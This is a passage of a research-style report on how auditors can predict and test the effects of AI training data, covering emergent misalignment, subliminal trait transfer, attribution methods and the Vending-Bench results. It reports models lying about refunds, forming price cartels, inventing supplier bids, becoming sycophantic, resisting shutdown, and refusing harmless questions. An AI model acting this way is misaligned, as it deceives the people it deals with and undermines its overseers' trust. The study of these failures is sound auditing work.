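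Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit plan but do not measure the effect. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. If the developer recorded raters' hours and assignments, an auditor could check whether their preferences shift late in long sessions or after distressing tasks. Public datasets usually lack these records.

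Other preferences may be real and stable but hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a preference written criteria can capture. They used 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, from votes on short stories to the acceptance of academic papers. They trained one model on the texts and another only on scores for written criteria, then compared how well the two predicted the judgments. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, math, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in creative writing and peer review. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the remainder, including criteria they had failed to discover, but they don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. The judgments came from editors, reviewers and the public, not from paid raters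 of chatbots.

If this carries over to chatbots, a developer could reasonably collect comparisons because it can't write down everything it wants. It would then intend something like "whatever good raters prefer", which neither the guidelines nor a list of features would fully describe. The auditor could still query the reward model, but should hesitate to call a preference accidental just because nobody wrote it down.

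A developer that can state its rules can leave a much clearer record. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a system in which a language model answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which response is preferred. For example, the ranking puts a justified refusal above partial help. An auditor can recompute every preference from the stored answers and see which rule produced it.

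The rules and the ranking are direct evidence of what the developer wanted to reward. The stored answers can still be wrong, because the language model may have misread a prompt, and recomputing the preference from them would repeat the mistake. In a test on 200 prompts that people had also labeled, the model gave unusable output for eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. The system produces no preference when this happens, so an auditor would also have to check which prompts are missing.

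## Predicting behavior from the data before testing the model

An auditor who samples the fine-tuning data might find that the assistant praises a bad plan in 2% of the examples. Most obviously, the trained model might sometimes flatter people who share bad plans. It might also flatter people about their medical decisions, pick up a habit with no visible connection to flattery, or hardly change at all. The auditor can't tell which from the examples alone, because the outcome depends on how the model generalizes, meaning what it does with prompts unlike the ones it trained on. Developers get this wrong too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, notes that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data that turned out to make the model more dishonest.

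### Narrow data with broad effects

A side effect is a change in behavior outside the subject matter of the data that caused it. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and found the same effect with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for an auditor to spot by reading the data.

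The effect can be serious without being frequent. In one test in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a version of Ai2's Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions 4.48% of the time. If the rate were the same for every question, someone who asked each one once would have a 69% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions chosen, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. So an auditor should predict a specific behavior, such as flattering users about medical decisions, and not just "misalignment".

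Training data doesn't have to contain anything bad to change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it started to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, which they call an example of weird generalization. Ye and colleagues collected hundreds of other datasets that push a small model toward the same persona, and 85% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested.

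In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from data written by a "teacher" model, even though the data is unrelated to the trait. In the standard demonstration, a teacher instructed to love owls writes only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls. Skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and training on those answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student start out as the same model, which is not rare because developers often train a model on answers from a related one.

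None of these side effects is evidence of what a developer wanted. An auditor who found the bird names in a company's data would reasonably infer that somebody wanted the model to know about birds.

### How well researchers and an AI model predicted side effects

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether experts can predict the side effects of training by reading the data. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, excluded four who failed an attention check, and collected 168 predictions about 64 datasets from the other 21. For each dataset, participants saw ten of the roughly 150 examples, could open the rest, and then picked which of eight behaviors training on it would produce. The options included encouraging drunk driving, resisting shutdown, losing composure when criticized, and acting like someone from the 19th century.

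One dataset in the collection shows how hard it can be to predict a model's behavior from its training data. Users ask how to stretch a rotisserie chicken over two dinners or what to put in taco meat instead of cumin, and the assistant gives friendly, sensible answers. A small model trained on these conversations told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that it was fine to drive home.

The researchers chose correctly 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, got 86%. It may seem odd that guessing among eight options succeeds half the time. After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that most of the datasets bring out several behaviors, about four of the eight on average. They trained a model on each dataset twice more and counted a prediction as correct if it named the target behavior or any other that appeared both times. The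 study's original scoring accepted only the target, which gives much lower numbers:

| What counts as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any behavior that the dataset brings out | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol made three attempts at each dataset, 192 in all, and missed the target in 82 of them. In 64 of those misses it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of these answers counted as correct because resistance to shutdown was such a common side effect. It appeared with 43 of the 64 datasets. Someone who gave that answer every time, without opening a single file, would have scored 67% and beaten the researchers. (Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer.)

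The stricter count is therefore stronger evidence that the AI model is better than people at reading data. A blind guesser can't do well on it by repeating one answer, and the model's 57% is far above the researchers' 21%. The researchers did only slightly better than chance under both counts. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset and opened more than the first ten examples in 35% of trials. That isn't obviously careless, but an auditor on a real job would probably take longer.

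The study may also make prediction look harder than it usually is. All the datasets are synthetic, and Ye and colleagues built the collection to contain side effects that readers don't expect. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, and any one effect could be diluted or cancelled in a commercial mix of a million. Ye and colleagues also found the datasets by searching with a model that had only 1.7 billion weights. Most of the effects carried over to other models with up to 14 billion weights, but the surprising ones did so less often. Of the datasets whose target behavior three AI auditors had all missed, 53% produced it in all five other models, compared with 84% of those whose target all three had identified. Many of the effects are also weak. When Ye and colleagues retrained on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% produced their target behavior again by the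 same standard.

The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants had a list of eight answers and knew that at least one was right. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to name up to four side effects of each dataset in its own words, it fully matched the target behavior for only 19% of the datasets. For another 19%, none of its suggestions came close.

### Forecasting whether a given failure will appear

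An auditor worried about flattery needs to know whether the training data will make the model flatter more. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about such effects. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as sycophancy or deception, and asks for the probability that training will meaningfully increase that failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and tested them on multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option.

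The main measure of forecasters was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frontier models that read 100 examples and gave a number scored between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so well at picking from a list of eight, was right on 48.8% of questions in a set where guessing gives 50%. These results are compatible because recognizing which change a dataset causes is a different task from judging whether it causes a particular change at all. Models did no better when asked to forecast how training would affect them, with a score of 0.448.

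Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting the forecast into four parts:

- how often this failure increased in earlier training runs, whatever the data;
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward this failure, as judged by an AI model that samples and searches it;
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward its worst failure of any kind;
- how often the model already picked the misaligned option before training.

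A logistic regression fitted on weaker models and other datasets turned these into a probability. It scored 0.801 on the five strongest models, all held out from the fitting. The third part counted far more than the second in its predictions. This is consistent with emergent misalignment, in which a dataset that strongly teaches one kind of misbehavior tends to cause others. The auditor should therefore worry about flattery even if the worst thing in the data is, say, deliberately bad code.

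How useful is a score of 0.801? In the balanced set the method was right 69.7% of the time, but in the original test questions only about 22% of the failures increased. Suppose the method catches 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it would flag 154 of the 220 real failures and 234 of the 780 others:

P(failure, given a flag) = 154 / (154 + 234) ≈ 40%

P(failure, given no flag) = 66 / (66 + 546) ≈ 11%

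A flag would nearly double the auditor's estimate, and the absence of one would halve it. The auditor could use this to decide what to test first, but would need much stronger evidence to report that a model misbehaves.

The benchmark's failures are also answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from a real post-training dataset, UltraChat, all four models trained on the rest either did better on the multiple-choice questions than with the full dataset or tied with the next-best filter. In an open-ended audit of one of them, GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. Every dataset had only 1,000 examples. The researchers also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the method works for preference data or reinforcement learning.

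These studies mostly concern data that wasn't designed to evade their forecasters. A hostile supplier could design such data, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Predictions from a model's internal activity

An auditor with the model's weights can also run the data through the model and examine its internal activity instead of reading the text. Much of this work starts from persona vectors. To get one for flattery, a researcher has the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to flatter and once with instructions to be frank, records the internal activity each time, and subtracts the frank average from the flattering one. The result is a long list of numbers, called a direction, that roughly represents "more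 flattering". The auditor can then measure how far the training answers lie along this direction. If they average 2.1 and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 0.6 (invented numbers), the data probably pushes the model toward flattery, even if no single answer looks bad.

This only works for traits that the auditor thought to make a vector for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that doesn't need a vector for each trait. They call the task Data2Behavior. The method runs the untrained model over the training examples and averages its internal activity at the last token of each one:

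h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

It then asks the untrained model a test question, such as what its favorite place is, and adds a multiple of that average to the activity a at each layer:

new activity = a + α × h

If the model now names New York more often, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. Because no training takes place, the method needs less computing time, which for one dataset was 449 seconds instead of 2,519.

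Wang and colleagues tested it on four datasets meant to shift a preference without mentioning it. They write that the method "reliably captures the direction and magnitude" of the changes. These are their results for one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Preference for | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
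| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the change, and the one for New York is completely wrong. Wang and colleagues call the New York result an anomaly and leave it to future work, but one miss in four is a lot for a method described as reliable.

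Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also cut how often the model picked New York, to 0.8%. The drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, and the biased data may have pushed the model slightly toward New York, which would partly defend the prediction. But an auditor wants to know what the trained model will do, and one who relied on this prediction would have expected it to pick New York nearly every time, when it almost never did.

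The choice of α is a more basic problem. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which an auditor can't do before training because nobody knows then which result is best. With the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the predictions from about 18–21%, depending on how many examples went into the average, to between 0% and 12%. The method would be much more convincing if its users chose α using some datasets and then used the same value to predict the effects of others.

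It did somewhat better at predicting unsafe answers. Qwen3-14B gave these 40.75% of the time before training, 45.4% after training on insecure code and 47.85% after training on secure code. The predictions were 44.85% for insecure code and 45.05% for secure code. The secure code did more harm here, which doesn't quite fit simple accounts of emergent misalignment, though the difference is small.

### Whether emergent misalignment is ordinary learning

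Persona vectors are consistent with a popular explanation of emergent misalignment. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice are what a malicious character would write, so a model trained on them may learn to play that character everywhere. If that is right, the auditor mainly has to ask what kind of person would have written the training data.

Li and colleagues think this makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. In their view, a model trained on bad answers gives more bad answers to prompts that resemble the training prompts, as one would expect of any learning. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity before this training. Then they trained the model and had an AI judge score its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers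 to prompts farther from the training data tended to be less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73.

To see what happens when a model really is playing a villain, they also took models not trained on insecure code and told them to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers to imitate. These models misbehaved too, but their misbehavior had no consistent relationship with distance from the insecure code.

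Two further experiments should make an auditor cautious about relying on a single persona vector. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across these and similar rewrites, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, so the format of the data had a large effect. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical model's own direction cut it to 1.3%. If both models had learned the same evil character, removing the insecure-code direction should have lowered the rate too.

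This is good evidence against a persona that appears equally strongly on every prompt. It doesn't rule out a persona that gets stronger the closer a prompt is to the training data. The correlation also somewhat overstates how well the method predicts behavior, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the model layer where the relationship was strongest. They also started from datasets already known to cause misalignment. Distance can help an auditor choose which prompts to test, but it can't establish whether an unfamiliar dataset is dangerous.

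Even those predictions can fail after small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how evil the answers were by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale, and distance didn't reliably predict these changes. Small differences in the training data can matter just as much. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. An auditor who reads the data only for content would miss the difference in length.

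Prediction becomes more dependable if the auditor can test the trained model on one topic. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on flawed answers about a single subject and compared how often the flaw appeared there and elsewhere. For each pair of subjects, nearly all the models fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

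Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 20% into −0.84. Suppose a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 for medical advice and home repairs. If the trained model gives unsafe medical advice 80% of the time, the formula predicts unsafe repair advice 47% of the time. If the medical rate is 20%, the predicted repair rate is 18%.

For sycophancy the two rates were roughly equal, so a model that learned to flatter users on 60% of legal questions would flatter them on about 60% of financial ones. If a company's data contains flattery on just one subject and the model has clearly learned it, the auditor should expect to find flattery on others. For models not used to fit the line, the predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy rates and 67% of the variation in rates of unsafe advice.

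Mukherjee and colleagues also found support for Cen and Alur's point that the same data can produce different models. Using the same examples, they found that unsafe behavior spread less to other subjects when training adjusted only a model's last three layers than when it adjusted only the first three. Changing common settings such as the learning rate mostly affected how strongly the model learned the flaw itself. An auditor who wants to predict side effects therefore has to ask for the training settings as well as the data.

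### Recovering a trait that the text doesn't show

An auditor can't detect subliminal learning by reading the training data. For example, reading number sequences won't reveal that a model that preferred owls generated them. The trait still leaves a trace, which an auditor may be able to recover from the weights of the model trained on the data.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through numbers it writes. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats when animals come up, and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers ends up with much the same shift, so it likes cats too. The effects on numbers are mostly specific to each model, which would explain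 why the trait rarely passes between different models.

This can help predict which traits a student will learn from the data. The researchers added the direction for each of 16 animals to a model not yet trained on the data and measured how often it then named that animal as its favorite. Students generally learned to prefer the animals for which this worked. It had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and the students didn't learn those preferences either. To use this method, the auditor must already have a trait in mind.

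Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, removed that requirement. If a model wrote the data while following a hidden instruction, then in theory that instruction is the one that makes the data most probable. So the auditor can look for the instruction s that minimizes the average of

−log P(answer | question, s)

over the dataset. Trying every possible sentence is out of the question. Instead, the method first finds a string of numbers that works as an instruction but isn't made of words. Then it asks the model to put this into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that make the data most probable.

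The researchers ran the method five times on each of four datasets of 10,000 number sequences, and 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". In a more conventional approach, an AI model read examples and proposed instructions over many rounds, but it named the animal in none of its 20 runs. For the cat data, it proposed an instruction about solving number puzzles, which is probably what a human reader would have written.

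Hu and colleagues also recovered sycophancy and misalignment from ordinary preference data that other software had selected to carry those traits. This is closer to what an auditor would face, but every example in these datasets served the same hidden trait. The method may struggle with a commercial dataset in which only a few thousand examples out of a million do. It also found the trait in some datasets that didn't change the student trained on them. These were false alarms only in a sense, because training the student differently on the same data did bring the trait out.

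### When good examples change too little

The opposite failure is less dramatic but may well be more common. A developer adds thousands of examples of good behavior, and an auditor reads them and is reassured, but the model improves only in situations much like the examples.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on transcripts in which an assistant declines to do wrong. This reduced misbehavior only modestly, even on tests much like the transcripts. They also found that training directly on cases like the test could improve the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, however, carried over well to how the model itself behaved. An auditor who judged datasets by how closely they matched the risk would have wrongly expected the transcripts of an assistant declining to do wrong to work better than the advice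 data.

The problem persists. Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This account deserves more weight than a company's usual remarks about its training because it comes from a developer with full access to its own data and describes results the developer didn't want.

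Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of conversations where they share something of their own, and a tenth of those conversations are about business plans. The company adds 10,000 frank answers about business plans, and flattery on that subject drops to 2%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate is:

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%

Anyone who read the new examples would correctly conclude that the company wanted frankness. But the model would still flatter nearly as many people as before, including almost everyone who used to get empty praise for a poem or a job application.

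The evidence doesn't show that bad habits spread and good ones don't, because studies of side effects and studies of alignment training differ in too many ways. Most experiments on side effects train a model on one small, concentrated dataset and look for any change at all. Alignment training is only one part of a model's training, and developers judge it by whether it fixes problems that other parts may be making worse. An auditor can reasonably make separate predictions for the subjects the data covers and those it doesn't, with much less confidence in the second.

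## Testing whether the data had the predicted effect

Experts who read training data do only slightly better than chance at predicting its side effects, and AI models also make many mistakes, so an auditor has to test any prediction on a model. Finding the predicted behavior isn't enough. If the data contains flattery and the model flatters, the model may still have picked up the habit from web text or thumbs-up clicks. There are four main ways to test for a connection, listed here from weakest to strongest:

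| Test | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the model questions that the data suggests | Queries, plus some of the data | Hours of work, little computing | Blaming the data for a habit that came from elsewhere |
| Trace an answer back to training examples | The data, and for some methods the weights and copies saved during training | From one AI reading of the dataset to several training passes | Mistaking similar examples for causes |
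| Train a small open model on the suspect data | The suspect data | Often less than a day of computing | Assuming that the company's model reacts the same way |
| Retrain the company's model without the suspect data | The starting model, the rest of the data and the settings | Up to a full repeat of post-training, preferably several | Missing an effect because other data teaches the same habit |

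### Asking questions that the data suggests

Queries are most informative when the auditor predicts behavior so peculiar that little except the data would explain it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on Ai2's Tülu 3 in *Chunky Post-Training*. The title refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose. A model can learn accidental patterns in a chunk as well as the intended lesson.

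In one part of Tülu 3's math data, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the rest of the math data. In that same part, 65% of the answers used sympy, a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other math questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's output.

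Researchers reworded 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The results for Qwen2, a model from another developer, barely changed, which suggests that the new wording hadn't simply made the questions harder.

An auditor could test for flattery in the same way. If most of the flattering examples begin with "I've been working on", the auditor can ask the company's model and other models for feedback on the same plans with and without those words. If the phrase increases flattery only in the company's model, the examples are probably the cause.

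An auditor can also use one developer's data to find questions to ask another developer's model. Murray and colleagues built an automated search that combines up to five features of Tülu 3's training prompts, has an AI model write new prompts with those features, and favors the features that produced the worst answers. The search found odd behavior in 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also said no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but never said no in 20 tries of "Isn't 2+5=7?"

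Examples meant to make Haiku less quick to give in to users may have taught it to contradict them. But Anthropic hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check this. The researchers also found that Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced such failures in Claude models. An auditor should therefore test a model without its system prompt to look for effects of the data, and with it to see how the model behaves for users.

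### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes one method, TracIn, which uses copies of the model that the developer saved during training. For each copy, the auditor works out how every weight would have to change to make a certain training example more probable (g₁), and how it would have to change to make the flattering answer more probable (g₂). The influence of the example is:

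influence = sum over saved copies of η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. In a model with only two weights, if g₁ is (2, −1) and g₂ is (1, 1), the product is 2 − 1 = 1. With η = 0.01, that copy contributes 0.01 to the influence. This is positive, so training on the example made flattery slightly more likely. A real model has billions of weights, and the auditor has to repeat the calculation for every example. For each saved copy, that takes roughly as much computing as one training pass through the data.

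An auditor has reason to doubt the results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted examples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts the model toward and away from an answer, then measures which training examples the model predicts better or worse as a result.

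Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company could do this to clear a dataset or an auditor to condemn it, so both should agree on the method before anyone runs it.

Murray and colleagues did not use gradients. They had a language model list ten features of each prompt and ten of each answer in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. To explain a bad answer, one AI judge described the answer without being told what was wrong, and another picked the features most responsible for the problem. Software then found the 1,000 closest matches among the features of the training answers and counted what the prompts for those answers had in common.

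This explained why Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with very formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. An auditor should always compare a count like 831 with how common the feature is in the whole dataset, because the count would be unremarkable if most prompts were formal.

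Sometimes a keyword search is enough to find the training data behind a behavior. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and the researchers found several training examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of that phone. Whoever wrote them presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

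Tülu 3 also sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. The likely cause is 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples, which teach it to name Ai2 as its own maker. A random sample of 1,000 examples would probably include none of these, and an auditor who did see them would find nothing wrong, since Ai2 had good reason to want its model to identify its maker.

### Training comparison models

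To find out whether suspicious examples caused a behavior, someone has to change the data and train a model on it. Fine-tuning a small open model on the suspect examples is a version of this test that takes little compute and can take less than an hour. The auditor should also train a second copy on frank answers to the same prompts, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's behavior.

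Training a small model only on flattery will probably exaggerate the effect, since flattery may be 2% of the company's data. It's better to mix the examples into ordinary data at the original rate. Even a small share can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Dolci, a newer collection of post-training data from Ai2, and altered the answers for 5% of the prompts to display traits such as overconfidence or avoiding conflict. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, learned every trait they tried.

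With fully released data, researchers can also run the stronger test of removing examples and training again. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", which the assistant corrects. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about true inventions. Removing false-premise examples or adding true ones reduced the wrong denials. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so Ai2 could apparently have fixed the problem with a model that still corrected most false premises.

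The 250 examples were only partly responsible for the wrong denials. They belong to a set of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users, and leaving out the rest of the set reduced the wrong denials further. An auditor who removed only the examples that looked like the failure would have underestimated how much the data contributed.

In the simplest and most convincing case, Tülu 3 often ends answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

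These experiments left out the full reinforcement learning stage. In the models that Ai2 released, later training strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. The habits generally didn't disappear. They also appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights, which gives some support to using small models as stand-ins for larger ones, at least when they share a training recipe.

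Preference data is harder to test because a single comparison can teach many things at once. Bhalla and colleagues predicted what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from Dolci's preference data, then trained the model on it and checked their predictions. To make the predictions, they recorded the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers, used a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into features, and grouped features that tended to occur together. If a group was more active in the preferred answers, they predicted that training would strengthen it.

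The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed overall. They explained 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompts, even though those prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for prompts unlike the training data.

Their tool also found examples that reward the assistant for complying with unsafe requests. As predicted, training on the preference data made all four models tested, which had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, refuse fewer harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which Ai2 may have wanted. If so, the loss of safeguards could be a side effect of a reasonable goal.

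The tool found a group of physics prompts where the preferred answers went along with the user's speculation, and preference training made the model more sycophantic about physics. But the model had already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before preference training, which barely changed those scores. An auditor who tested only the finished model could easily have blamed the preference data for the high general scores, so it's important to test the starting model too.

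Removing data can also fail to remove a behavior. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out preference examples containing questionable fan fiction, but training still made the model more inclined to write it. They later found many more such examples in the fine-tuning data from an earlier stage. Their explanation is that other preference examples strengthened what the model had learned from those earlier examples. An auditor who had seen only the preference data might have taken the failed removal as proof that the removed examples were harmless.

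### What happened when Anthropic removed business training

Outsiders can't run these experiments on most commercial models. They can judge the business-skills training that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 only by comparing that model with the next release.

The comparison comes from Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers by email, negotiate, and set prices, and some suppliers are frauds. Andon Labs, which built the test, had reported that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds.

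Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI agents that try to exploit the model. It then found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the new model, though it still fixed prices, less often than Opus 4.7. But it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high.

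It seems natural to conclude that the training had taught Opus 4.7 both to lie and to spot liars. The final balances are a reason for caution:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 at both effort settings, but the gap was $7,945 at Max and only $2,184 at High. Andon Labs noticed that at Max effort Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and may have forgotten information it needed to run the shop. So nearly three-quarters of the gap at Max effort could be due more to memory problems than to the missing business training.

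The honesty result has other possible explanations too. Two releases can differ in their data, training settings and much else, and any of these differences could have made Opus 4.8 more honest. In a controlled retraining, Anthropic would start from the same model and change only the business training. It would also train each version several times, since even runs on identical data can turn out differently.

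Anthropic may well have run such a comparison internally, because it says it investigates how different training environments affect alignment. But its published explanation doesn't describe an experiment or give the size of the effect. The explanation is fairly credible, because the company was admitting a mistake and accepted worse business results to correct it, but outsiders have no independent evidence for it. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the removal as only the likely cause of the model's "backsliding" in adversarial situations.

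Later releases make the results harder to interpret. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released soon after Opus 4.8, formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. With so few runs, a difference that large in either direction would happen by chance about 10% of the time. In its own, much broader assessment, Anthropic rated the underlying model roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance and made up supplier bids during the test.

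Anthropic had written in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. The lies may have returned because of this new training, or for an unrelated reason. An auditor with the list of training environments for each release could at least find out whether Anthropic had brought back the business training.

### Testing the flattery claim

The auditor of the invented company has now found that in 20,000 of the million fine-tuning examples, the assistant praises a weak plan, usually a business plan. Before testing, the auditor writes down two predictions: removing these examples will reduce flattery about business plans by at least 10 percentage points, and it will also reduce flattery about other subjects.

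The company agrees to retrain its model from the same starting point. One version gets all the data and another gets everything except the flattering examples. A third goes without 20,000 random examples, in case simply having less data makes a difference. The company trains each version three times. The auditor then writes 400 new prompts, half about weak business plans and half about weak poems, job applications and the like, and has a judge score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. These are the (invented) average rates of flattery:

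| Training data | Business plans | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 40% | 20% |
| Without 20,000 random examples | 41% | 19% |
| Without the 20,000 flattering examples | 16% | 14% |

With 200 prompts in each group, the margin of error on a difference is at most about nine percentage points. The drop of 24 points for business plans is far outside it, so the first prediction was right. The drop of six points for other subjects could be chance. The auditor could reasonably write:

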